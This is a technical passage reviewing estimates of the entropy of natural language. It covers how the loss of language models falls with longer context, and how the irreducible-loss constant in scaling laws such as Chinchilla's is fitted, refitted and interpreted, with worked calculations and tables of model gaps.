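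The measured losses fall much more slowly. Going from 31 to 511 tokens multiplies the context by 16, which should divide the entropy by about four. At that rate, LLaMA-7B's loss would have dropped from 0.914 to about 0.23 bits instead of 0.709. The conjecture could still hold, since the loss is only an upper bound and a better predictor might get more out of the longer context. But Hilberg's evidence stopped at 100 letters, and the models' losses do not continue the steep decline he saw there.

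A more flexible version of the conjecture keeps the power law but allows a limit $h$ above zero:

$$H(N) = h + A\,N^{-\eta}$$

Here $H(N)$ is the entropy of the next character given $N$ characters of context, $A$ is a constant, and $\eta$ is the decay exponent. Hilberg originally claimed that $h = 0$ and $\eta = 1/2$. Under this formula, the total entropy of $n$ characters is roughly $hn + Bn^{\beta}$, where $B$ is another constant and $\beta = 1-\eta$.

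Researchers can measure the power law without knowing $h$. They take two neighbouring blocks of $n$ characters and ask how much information the first gives about the second. This mutual information is the entropy of the two blocks taken separately minus their entropy taken together:

$$2\,(hn + Bn^{\beta}) - \left(2hn + B(2n)^{\beta}\right) = (2 - 2^{\beta})\,B\,n^{\beta}$$

The terms with $h$ cancel, so growth in the mutual information is evidence that distant text helps prediction, but we can't use it to determine whether the entropy rate is zero.

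Dębowski (2023), in *Multiperiodic Processes*, describes an artificial source in which each token pairs one of infinitely many yes-or-no questions with its fixed answer. The source picks the questions at random, some often and most rarely, so the choice always remains uncertain and the entropy rate is positive. The answer adds one bit the first time a question comes up and nothing after that. As the text goes on, fewer of the questions are new, and the entropy per token falls toward its positive limit as a power law. Dębowski also constructs sources with the same power-law behavior and an entropy rate of zero.

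Most researchers assume that the entropy rate of natural language is positive, and Dębowski gives reasons to doubt claims that it is zero. Hilberg's argument for a zero rate used little data, and fitting a curve with an unknown limit can be numerically unstable. Another argument relied on the length of the longest repeated passage in a text, but later proofs showed that this length is related to a measure of entropy other than Shannon's.

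### Four models at 10,000 characters

Scheibner and colleagues extended the measurements to contexts about a hundred times longer than Shannon's. They used three public models, OLMo 2 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 8B, and trained a fourth, with 1.7 billion parameters, on at most a hundredth as much data as the others. For the main comparison, they ran the first 4,096 tokens of each of 30,000 long web pages from C4 through the public models and averaged the loss at each position. Their own model could take only 2,048 tokens.

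At 100 characters of context, the models' losses were within Shannon's range. With less context the models differed considerably, but beyond 1,000 characters three of the four agreed almost perfectly. The loss was still falling at the longest contexts, though a little more slowly in the researchers' own model. The agreement is reassuring because the models differ in size, training data and vocabulary, but it does not show that they are close to the floor, since models of the same general design could all miss the same patterns.

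With OLMo 2 1B, the decline also continued on English Wikipedia. The plateau on poetry is harder to interpret because the samples were about 8,000 characters long, longer than most poems, so much of the distant context may have come from other poems. That could produce a plateau even if poets make good use of long-range structure.

Two changes in the model's predictions contributed about equally to the fall in average entropy as the context grew. First, a separate group of tokens appeared with predictive entropy close to zero, a pattern the researchers call "emergent certainty". With a short context, few tokens were nearly certain, and the rules of spelling and grammar, which need only a short context, did not produce such a group. A long name that a page has already used several times might be an example of the pattern, since the first token can be enough to predict the rest. Second, the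 remaining tokens became slightly easier to predict.

The researchers then looked for long-range structure without using a language model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurs at a distance $d$ in the text and calculated

$$I(d) = \sum_{c,c'} Q_d(c,c')\,\log_2\frac{Q_d(c,c')}{Q(c)\,Q(c')}$$

where $Q_d(c,c')$ is the frequency of the pair and $Q(c)$ that of a single character. If characters at that distance were independent, $I(d)$ would be zero. With 93 characters there are 8,649 possible pairs, and about a billion samples kept the counting error well below 0.0001 bits. In C4, strong correlations faded within 5 to 10 characters, but a weak one persisted for thousands, falling roughly as $d^{-0.12}$. On Wikipedia it was weaker and dropped off more sharply beyond 1,000 characters.

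This confirms that the long-range correlations are in the text and not an artefact of the models. It is weaker evidence that distant text improves prediction. A page full of prices has many digits at both ends, which produces a correlation at any distance, but a predictor could learn from the last few lines that the page is a price list. Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L²M*, make the general point with two artificial sources that have the same correlations between pairs of symbols. The mutual information between neighbouring blocks grows as a power law in one source and only logarithmically in the other. They also used Llama 3.1 405B to measure the mutual information between whole blocks of text from books and Wikipedia, and found power-law growth over thousands of tokens.

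The curves also depend on training. Scheibner and colleagues' own model quickly came close to its final loss at short contexts but kept improving slowly at long ones. If a model has not finished learning to use distant text, its loss will understate how much that text can help, so the true entropy may fall faster with context length than the measured loss does.

### How quickly the gains shrink

In Scheibner and colleagues' measurements, tokens with more context also came later in their documents, so if later parts of web pages are easier to predict for some other reason, that would look like a benefit of context. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, removed this problem by having four models predict the same 32 tokens repeatedly, each time with more of the preceding text. The models had between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and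 the texts were 500 old books and 500 long scientific documents, mostly around half a million characters each. The loss fell with each of twelve successive doublings of the context, to beyond 100,000 characters. The loss curves were nearly the same whether the tokens came from a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the document.

The reduction in loss from each doubling shrank as a power law, with an exponent $\eta$ between 0.27 and 0.38 depending on the model and the type of text. At $\eta = 0.3$, each doubling brings about 81% of the gain of the previous one. The larger model in both families had the higher exponent, so the measured value partly reflects the model, not only the text.

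The benefit depends on the order of the distant text as well as its vocabulary. When Lufkin and colleagues cut the earlier context into pieces and shuffled all but the nearest one, the context became less informative, especially when the pieces were short. For computer code, unlike prose, the gains stayed flat up to about 1,000 characters and then began to shrink.

The models' estimate of mutual information is the difference between two losses, each too high by an unknown amount, so it could be wrong in either direction. The researchers therefore estimated a lower bound on the true mutual information by comparing each passage's real preceding text with preceding text from elsewhere. For books, the bound was about 101 bits for blocks of 1,024 bytes and 1,282 bits for blocks of 65,536 bytes, fairly close to the direct estimates. At the longer length, the preceding block saves about 0.02 bits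 per byte over an equally long continuation. The sample was small, with 96 pairs of blocks at each length, but it suggests that the long-range information is real.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues measured the decay at much shorter contexts, up to a few tens of tokens. They trained models from scratch on increasing amounts of text until the early part of the loss curve stopped changing. The exponent was 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. Models with different designs gave consistent values. Cagnetta and colleagues criticise Scheibner and colleagues for testing models on text other than their training corpus, where the loss need not converge to the entropy. This is a fair objection to treating Scheibner and colleagues' curves as the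 entropy itself, but the curves are still upper bounds if the test text was new to the models.

These exponents do not imply a zero entropy rate, and a rough calculation suggests a positive one. On books, the predictive entropy of Lufkin and colleagues' models fell by 1.3 to 1.4 bits per token between 16 tokens of context and about 100,000 characters. If the power law with $\eta = 0.3$ holds at all context lengths, all longer contexts together would remove only about another 0.17 bits per token, or 0.04 bits per character. Llama 3.1 405B's loss of 0.54 bits per byte on the Pile is more than ten times that, so the loss of models like these would level off well above zero. If the exponent instead shrank to zero at greater lengths, every doubling of context would bring the same gain, and the loss could eventually fall much further.

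*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* likewise finds positive limits by fitting Scheibner and colleagues' curves with a formula derived from random grammars. The limits are 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character for the four models on C4, 0.69 for OLMo on Wikipedia and 1.20 on poetry. The formula fits well over most of the range, but for Llama and Qwen the measured loss keeps falling over the last fivefold increase in context, where the fitted curve is nearly flat. The limits are also specific to these models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the floor for C4 at 0.385 nats (0.56 bits) per byte, which is below all four C4 limits, so a better model could probably go below them with a limited context.

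### Can the structure of a text explain one bit per character?

Zhong and colleagues try to derive the entropy of text from the way it divides into parts. A story consists of a few episodes, each episode of a few scenes, and so on down to single tokens. Their model makes these divisions at random. It places $K-1$ dividers among the $N$ tokens of a text, which produces up to $K$ chunks, and then divides each chunk in the same way. The number of possible placements is

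$$Z_K(N) = \binom{N+K-1}{K-1}$$

and the model treats them all as equally likely. For ten tokens and $K = 4$ there are 286 placements, so the first division alone has an entropy of $\ln 286 = 5.7$ nats. Adding up the entropy of all the divisions gives a total that grows in proportion to the length of the text, and for $K = 4$ it is about 2.5 nats per token. Llama-3.3-70B's loss on the Reddit stories was 2.56.

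The researchers had two language models divide texts into meaningful chunks, then chose the value of $K$ that best reproduced the chunk sizes, without fitting it to that loss. The best value was 2 for AI-written children's stories, 3 for children's stories by people, 4 for the Reddit fiction and 6 for modern poetry. The entropies calculated from these values were close to the measured losses and rose in the same order.

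The close match is hard to take literally. Many different stories could divide into chunks of the same sizes, so the sizes do not determine the words. If the divisions had an entropy of 2.5 nats per token, only 0.06 of the 2.56 nats would be left for the choice of words. Real divisions are probably much more predictable than random ones. Zhong and colleagues found that the meaningful chunks followed clause boundaries far more often than random chunks did, and they acknowledge that the entropy is sensitive to how the smallest chunks divide. The similar ranking of genres may still reflect a connection between structure and predictability, but the agreement at 2.5 nats could be a coincidence. A better language model would have a lower loss on the same stories, while the figure from the random divisions would not change.

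## The irreducible-loss constant in scaling laws

One model's loss gives an upper bound on the entropy floor but doesn't show how far below it the floor lies. Researchers can estimate where the loss would stop falling by training many models of different sizes and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the decline. The level this formula approaches is the irreducible-loss constant, $E$, which many papers describe as the entropy of text. Two fits to the same set of experiments put $E$ at 1.69 and 1.82 nats per token. The difference of 0.13 nats is most of the gap between loss and $E$ that the second fit implies for a model with 70 billion parameters.

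### How a scaling law is fitted

Researchers train a series of models with different numbers of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$, and record each model's final loss. They then look for the five constants that bring this formula closest to the recorded losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training text grows. If both grow without bound, only $E$ remains. The exponents determine how fast the terms shrink. With $\alpha = 0.35$, a model ten times larger reduces the second term to 45% of its original value, and one a hundred times larger reduces it to 20%.

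The formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind study of how best to use a fixed amount of training computation. Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so for the same computation, a larger model must be trained on less text. The researchers trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. All were transformers, the neural-network design behind most current language models.

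Each term in the formula corresponds to a difference between predictors. The ideal predictor $f^*$ has the lowest possible loss given the preceding tokens, up to a maximum sequence length. The best possible transformer with $N$ parameters, $f_N$, does somewhat worse. The model that training actually produces after one pass through $D$ tokens, $\bar f_{N,D}$, does worse still. Its loss is therefore

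$$L(\bar f_{N,D}) = L(f^*) + \big[L(f_N) - L(f^*)\big] + \big[L(\bar f_{N,D}) - L(f_N)\big]$$

This equation is always true, because the added terms cancel. Hoffmann and colleagues then assume that the first bracket has the form $A/N^{\alpha}$ and the second $B/D^{\beta}$. They motivate these forms with theory for simpler networks and training methods, which suggests exponents of about 1/2, but their fit gave $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

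To fit the constants, they compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. They penalised errors below about 0.1% by their square and larger errors in proportion to their size, which limited the influence of runs that went badly. An optimiser then adjusted the constants until it found no further improvement. Because it can get stuck on a mediocre solution, they ran it from a grid of 4,500 combinations of starting values and kept the best result.

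### From no constant to 1.69 nats

The first widely used scaling laws for language models had no constant. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages. For models with enough data, they found

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, each doubling of a model's parameters lowers the loss by 5%. The loss would reach one nat at 88 trillion parameters and continue toward zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending but wrote that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

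"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reported two trends that cannot both continue indefinitely. In its most efficient training plan, the amount of data $D$ grows only as $C^{0.27}$, where $C$ is the computing budget. Loss falls with data as $D^{-0.095}$, so the limited data would let loss fall only as about $C^{-0.026}$. The measured trend with compute was steeper, at $C^{-0.050}$, and extended far enough, it would give a lower loss than the data allowed. The paper conjectured that the loss at which the two curves cross might be a rough estimate of the entropy per token.

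In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) added a constant to the scaling law and applied it to images, video and mathematics problems. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the rest of the loss as the KL divergence between the data and the model. They state that this interpretation assumes an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could match the data distribution exactly.

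For images, fits against model size and fits against compute gave nearly the same constants, 3.12 and 3.13 nats per token for images of 8 by 8 pixels and 2.20 and 2.21 for images of 32 by 32. On the smaller images, the models had nearly reached the constant. By the formula, a model with a billion parameters would have a loss about 0.02 nats per token above it, or roughly 4 nats for a whole image of 192 tokens. The two fits agreed less well for mathematics problems, giving constants of 0.28 and 0.14.

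Henighan and colleagues reported no constant for language. They wrote that even the largest language models of the time, including the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy. The loss on text was still following a slow power law and had not visibly begun to level off.

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated $E$ at 1.69 nats per token and wrote that it "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". At four to five characters per token, this is about 0.5 to 0.6 bits per character, less than half the rate that Shannon's guesser and Cover and King's bettors achieved.

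### A second fit to the same experiments

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a published chart that showed each training run as a dot coloured by its loss. The colour scale had 256 steps, which limited the precision of the recovered losses to about 0.01 nats. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five with unusually high losses, all from large models trained on very little text. Fitting the other 240 gave $E = 1.8172$, with $A = 482.01$ and $\alpha = 0.3478$ in the model-size term and $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$ in the data term.

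The original constants fitted the recovered data clearly worse, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the third term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their optimiser had also stopped too early, because they averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the values small enough to meet its stopping rule. One of the lead authors confirmed this.

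The new fit also resolves an inconsistency in the original paper. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance between model size and data in two other ways and trained their final model on 20 tokens per parameter. Their published formula implies that about 70 would have been best, while the refitted formula implies about 20. This is good evidence that the refit describes these experiments well, though a formula can predict the best balance correctly and still have the wrong irreducible loss.

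Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for $E$. Including the five unusual runs, which make up 2% of the data, raises the estimate to 1.89, an increase of more than twice that standard error.

### The gap of a 70-billion-parameter model

Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Its gap according to a scaling law is the sum of the second and third terms. With the published constants:

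$$\frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} = \frac{406.4}{4{,}868} + \frac{410.7}{2{,}517} = 0.083 + 0.163 = 0.247$$

With the refitted constants:

$$\frac{482.01}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.3658}} = \frac{482.01}{5{,}915} + \frac{2085.43}{27{,}737} = 0.081 + 0.075 = 0.157$$

The terms were added before rounding. The gap is about 0.25 nats per token (0.07 to 0.09 bits per character) in the first fit and 0.16 nats per token (0.05 to 0.06 bits per character) in the second. The table also includes the original fit without rounding and the refit with all 245 runs.

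| Fit | $E$ | Model-size term | Data term | Gap | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| The same, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 | 1.92 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 245 runs | 1.89 | 0.084 | 0.041 | 0.125 | 2.01 |

The four predicted losses are within 5% of each other, but the largest gap between predicted and irreducible loss is twice the smallest. The fits give similar estimates of how much a larger model would help, but different estimates of how much more training text would help. All four predictions are extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had less than a quarter as many parameters as Chinchilla and the longest training run used about a third as many tokens.

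### Why the losses determine E so weakly

No experiment measures $E$ directly. It depends on the curvature of the measured losses, and small errors in the losses can change the curvature a lot. Suppose three models with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, all trained on unlimited data, have losses of 2.600, 2.157 and 1.960 nats. The first tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 0.443 and the second by 0.197, which is 0.445 times as much. If every further tenfold increase brings 0.445 times the previous gain, all the future gains add up to

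$$0.197 \times \frac{0.445}{1-0.445} = 0.16$$

and $E$ is $1.96 - 0.16 = 1.80$. Now suppose the second loss was really 2.167 and the third 1.950, each only 0.01 away from the first version. The drops are then 0.433 and 0.217, the ratio is 0.501, and the future gains add up to 0.22. This puts $E$ at 1.73. Two errors of half a percent have raised the largest model's gap by more than a third. The exponent has changed too, from 0.35 to 0.30, because a lower limit and a slower approach to it produce nearly the same curve over the measured range.

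Using hundreds of training runs reduces random errors but not systematic ones. For example, if the larger models in a series were tuned slightly less well than the smaller ones, their losses would all be too high and the curve would seem to flatten early.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much scaling-law fits can vary under the standard fitting method. They took four published sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and a set from Meta's Llama 3, and fitted each with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and a similar grid of starting points. They then searched for other values of the formula's five constants that fitted the same runs at least as well, looking for those that predicted the highest and lowest losses at 300 times the largest training budget in the data. The two extremes differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted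 for reaching a given target loss. The true ranges may be wider, because the search could have missed more extreme fits.

Part of this ambiguity comes from poor optimisation. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a method that divides the possible constants into boxes, calculates a limit on how good any fit in each box could be, and discards the boxes that cannot contain the best fit. They used it to show that the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. Starting the optimiser from more points usually narrowed the range of predictions.

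Better optimisation does not always remove the problem, though. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed 74.6-fold in predicted compute. Proving equally tight limits for the four real datasets would have taken more computing power than was available, so it remains unclear how much of the 14- to 146-fold range a perfect optimiser would eliminate. These ranges also reflect the extremes among acceptable fits, and the most plausible fits may lie much closer together.

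The factors are so large partly because the loss falls slowly near the limit. In the refitted Chinchilla law, the gap between the loss and $E$ shrinks as about $C^{-0.178}$ when the compute $C$ is allocated optimally, so halving the gap, for example from 0.16 to 0.08 nats, takes about 50 times as much compute. An error of 0.08 nats in $E$ can therefore change a forecast of the compute needed by a similar factor.

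Tests on larger models also suggest caution. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula fits the complete dataset well. But when the formula was fitted only to the lower-compute runs, its predictions for the higher-compute runs got worse as the gap in compute grew. $E$ is the loss the formula predicts at infinite compute, which is further from the data than any of these tests.

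### Leaving the constant out

Although $E$ is very uncertain, leaving it out of the formula can distort the exponents. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the losses of six models from the Pythia research series, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a constant. Without it, the exponent for model size was too low by nearly a factor of two, and the squared error of the fit was almost ten times as large.

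The reason is that only the part of the loss above $E$ shrinks as a power law. If $L = E + A/N^{\alpha}$, the slope of the loss on a log-log plot is

$$\frac{d\ln L}{d\ln N} = -\alpha\,\frac{L-E}{L}$$

so the apparent exponent is $\alpha$ multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. In the refitted Chinchilla law with unlimited data, this share is 30% for a model with 100 million parameters and 16% for one with a billion. The true exponent of 0.348 then looks like 0.106 at the smaller size and 0.057 at the larger. Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076 lies between the two. They used different text and counted parameters differently, so the match is only approximate, but it suggests that their shallow power law and the steeper one with a constant could describe much the same behaviour.

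Including a constant greatly improves the fit but does not establish the constant's value. Barkeshli and colleagues also question the rest of the formula. On the recovered Chinchilla data, they fitted a separate curve for each model size and found data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the standard formula requires a single exponent for all sizes. The separate curves had about a sixth of the standard formula's squared error, partly because they have many more adjustable constants. But a small neural network and another general-purpose method also predicted runs left out of the fit better than the standard formula, with almost half the squared error.

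### A rival formula with a limit near zero

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, give an example where the choice of formula decides whether there is a floor at all. They trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of computer code, and measured the loss on private code that the training data did not include. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gave $E = 0.219$ nats per token. They then fitted the Farseer law, a more flexible formula in which the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model:

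$$L(N,D) = e^{-0.0047\,N^{0.239} - 0.8188} + e^{62.8936\,N^{-0.0614} - 14.0414}\cdot D^{-e^{-0.0209\,N^{0.1943} - 0.1826}}$$

As $N$ grows, the first term and the exponent of $D$ both go to zero, which leaves $e^{-14.04}$, or about 0.0000008 nats. The Farseer law fitted the 117 runs slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. The two formulas diverge quickly when $D$ is set to infinity.

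| Parameters | Loss with unlimited data, standard formula | Loss with unlimited data, Farseer law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 3.8 billion | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 100 billion | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 1 trillion | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Luo and colleagues trained three more models with a larger budget to test the predictions. The Farseer law was off by 0.1% to 1.0% and the standard formula by 1.7% to 3.5%. The standard formula predicted too high a loss all three times. An $E$ that is too high would cause this, but so could errors in the other constants.

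The tests favour the Farseer law as a forecasting tool within a modest range. They are weak evidence for a limit near zero, because the lowest loss in these three runs was 0.254, still above the standard formula's $E$ of 0.219. A loss well below 0.219 on the same code would decide between the two formulas, but it would not show that the loss can fall to zero.

Luo and colleagues also argue theoretically that a finite training corpus has near-zero empirical entropy, because contexts of thousands of tokens almost never recur in it. That entropy describes how well a model could do by memorising its training text. But the measured losses are for new code, so the relevant floor is the entropy of new code, in which programmers still choose names, comments and designs that nobody could predict with certainty.

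### Entropy of the text or limit of the recipe

Many researchers interpret $E$ as entropy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the entropy of natural text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to models that do not generate text strictly from left to right, and defines $E$ as the entropy of the process that produced the data. Arora and Goyal write that no model can have a loss below this constant on a large corpus.

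The fitted number contains up to three components:

$$E = H_T + \Delta + \varepsilon$$

Here $H_T$ is the entropy floor for the text and context length used in training. $\Delta$ is the gap that would remain if models of the same design, trained in the same way, had unlimited size and data, and it cannot be negative. The extrapolation error $\varepsilon$ can have either sign. $E$ equals the entropy floor if both $\Delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are zero. A positive $\Delta$ pushes $E$ above the floor, but a negative $\varepsilon$ can bring it below, so the fitted $E$ is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the floor.

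#### The context in the floor

Even with no error and a perfect design, $E$ would not equal the entropy rate. A model processes text in windows of maximum length $T$, and its training loss is an average over all positions in the window. The first tokens are harder to predict because they have little context. Cagnetta and colleagues show that the loss of a model that learns the true distribution converges to the average conditional entropy across all positions in the window, which is the entropy of the whole window divided by its length.

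The source that flips one of two hidden coins has an entropy rate of 0.722 bits, but a perfect model with a window of two flips has an average loss of 0.952 bits, the mean of 1 and 0.904. A larger model or more training data would not lower that loss, but a longer window would. Hoffmann and colleagues' formal definition includes this restriction, since their ideal predictor sees at most a fixed number of preceding tokens, but their phrase "entropy of natural text" omits it.

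The constant $E$ also depends on the mixture of text used for training. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 45% selected web pages, 30% books, 10% pages from C4, 10% news, 4% code and 1% Wikipedia. Chinchilla's loss on different parts of the Pile ranged from 0.34 bits per byte for code to 0.55 for old books and over 1.0 for chat logs. More code in the mixture would therefore probably have lowered $E$, even though English would have been no more predictable.

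The constant also depends on the vocabulary. Luo and colleagues' 0.219 and Hoffmann and colleagues' 1.69 come from different text and different vocabularies, so their ratio does not measure how much more predictable code is than prose.

#### The design and the training method

Whether $\Delta$ is zero depends on what an unlimited version of the model could learn. The optimistic view is that a large enough transformer can represent almost any pattern in its context window and will learn it given enough data. Henighan and colleagues' image results are consistent with this view, because the fits for model size and compute gave nearly the same constant. But both fits used the same kind of model, so any pattern that such models never learn would raise both constants equally.

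Barkeshli and colleagues' results on ordinary text show how far a fitted constant can be from the floor. They trained two-layer transformers on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. With 100 tokens of context, the fitted $E$ was 2.80 nats per token. In their main comparison, they used 50 tokens of context and a different scheme for setting the initial weights and learning rates, and estimated $E$ at 3.18 for the same collection. The shorter context accounts for some of this difference, and the fitting methods also differed.

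Neither number can be close to the floor if larger models' results on similar text are a guide. Kimi-K2-Base's loss on educational web pages was 0.64 bits per byte with at most 512 bytes (about 100 tokens) of context. At four to five bytes per token, this is roughly 1.8 to 2.2 nats per token, well below 2.80. Two-layer networks are an extreme case, and Hoffmann and colleagues used much deeper models. Still, nothing in the fit to the two-layer networks indicated that a different design could achieve a loss far below the "irreducible" one.

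The training method could matter for deeper models too. Barkeshli and colleagues note that small models often fall short because training does not find a good solution, even when one exists at that size. A better optimiser would lower their losses, and if it helped some sizes more than others, the whole curve would change. They add that their fitted constants were sensitive to the range of runs included.

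#### A test on sources with known entropy

One way to test the entropy interpretation is to train models on artificial text whose entropy is known. In one experiment, Barkeshli and colleagues made a random network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 connections, and generated sequences by moving from each point to one of its neighbours, all equally likely. Each point is a token. The entropy of a step is the logarithm of the current point's number of neighbours, and it averages about 2.6 nats for this network.

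For a simple learner that counts how often each step occurs, they calculated the expected loss after $D$ steps:

$$L \approx H + \frac{2M-n}{2D}$$

where $H$ is the entropy rate, $M$ the number of connections and $n$ the number of points. For this network the second term is about $49{,}000/D$, or 0.005 nats after ten million steps. The constant is exactly the entropy here, because counting eventually yields the true probabilities.

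Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers on these sequences and fitted their losses with a constant, but they do not discuss whether it matched the known entropy. For another artificial source, which picks each token using only the frequencies of token pairs in real text, they used the lowest fitted constant, 5.40 nats, as an estimate of the entropy. They could have calculated the exact entropy from the frequency table and compared the two. Their experiments do not establish whether fitted constants recover a known entropy, even for sources much simpler than language.

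A match would support the method but would not prove that it works on real text. A two-layer transformer can learn a table of token pairs, so $\Delta$ should be close to zero for that source, whereas natural text may contain patterns that current designs learn very slowly or not at all. Researchers can refute a fitted $E$ for real text by training a model that reaches a lower loss on the same text with the same context, but failing to reach a lower loss does not confirm $E$, because the floor could still be lower.

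## How far current models are from the floor

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 77 public checkpoints (saved versions of models) on web pages from the summer of 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lowest loss, at 0.334 nats per byte. The researchers estimate the entropy floor of the same pages at 0.317, which would make the gap about 5% of the model's loss. But the floor could be as low as 0.260, which would make the gap 22%. Smaller models are much further from the floor, and for most of them one can prove a sizeable gap without estimating the floor.

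### The test on recent web pages

The test passages are long English prose from the August 2026 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cleaned the pages in much the same way as C4's. To make the two samples more alike, they took only one page from each group of websites that also appears in C4. This produced 96 passages with about 430,000 scored bytes. Each model processes up to 1,024 tokens of a passage, and the first 64 provide context but do not count towards the loss.

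All the public checkpoints are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They range from 7 million to more than 600 billion parameters.

### Estimating the floor and its range

The researchers were studying ensembles, which are groups of models with pooled predictions, and needed a floor to work out how much of the gap an ensemble removes. For the estimate they used 28 groups of similar models from five families, none with more than about 15 billion parameters. They described the average loss in each group as

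$$L = E + A_g N^{-\alpha_g} + c_g N^{-\gamma_g}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $g$ is the family. The last term is the part of the loss that would disappear if one pooled a very large number of such models. They fitted this term first, from the measured benefit of pooling, which does not depend on the floor. Eleven constants remained: $A$ and $\alpha$ for each of the five families, and one floor $E$ for all of them.

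The best fit gave $E$ = 0.317. To find the range, the researchers fixed $E$ at other values, refitted the other ten constants each time, and recorded the squared error. They kept every value with an error of at most 1.26 times the minimum, the threshold from an F-test at the 95% level for 28 measurements and 11 constants. These values ranged from 0.260 to 0.352. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss rules out a floor above 0.334, so the final range is 0.260 to 0.334.

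The fitted range is best read as a sensitivity range rather than a true confidence interval, because the test assumes independent, normally distributed errors of equal size. The fit also assumes that loss in all five model families falls toward the same floor as a power law, and such fits are ambiguous even with many more training runs. About the top fifth of the range was above the loss of an existing model, which rules out that part, but no comparable check is possible at the lower end.

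### The gaps of particular models

Delphi-9.7B, a model with 9.7 billion parameters from the open research project Marin, had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte over three training runs. Its gap is therefore $0.446 - 0.317 = 0.129$ nats per byte, or 29% of its loss. Over the range of possible floors, the gap is between 0.11 and 0.19. The table shows the same calculation for other models, with all figures in nats per byte.

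| Model | Loss | Gap at a floor of 0.317 | Gap over the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.588 | 0.271 | 0.254 to 0.328 |
| Delphi-9.7B | 0.446 | 0.129 | 0.113 to 0.186 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 0.078 | 0.061 to 0.135 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 0.048 | 0.032 to 0.105 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.353 | 0.035 | 0.019 to 0.092 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 0.023 | 0.007 to 0.080 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0.016 | 0 to 0.074 |

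The last row contains a zero because the researchers capped the range at DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's own loss, so the zero is not evidence that the model has reached the floor.

Delphi's tokens averaged 4.9 bytes on these pages, so its gap is about 0.63 nats per token. Since $e^{0.63} \approx 1.9$, the ideal predictor would give the correct token almost twice the probability that Delphi gives it, as a geometric average. The ratio is much larger at some tokens and below one at others. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's tokens were the same length, its average ratio would be 1.08 at the central floor and 1.44 at the lowest.

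The older C4 pages have a higher estimated floor, 0.385, but similar gaps. GLM-4.5-Base is 0.032 above that floor and DeepSeek-V3-Base is 0.045 above it. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but both floors were estimated with the same method and model families, so an error in the method could affect both.

### A separate floor for short contexts

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained small models to predict text one byte at a time, using FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They tested these models on 512-byte sequences from other pages in the collection. Extrapolating the losses of public models under the same conditions gave a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. Kimi-K2-Base had the lowest loss, 0.638, which is 0.044 bits (0.031 nats) above the floor.

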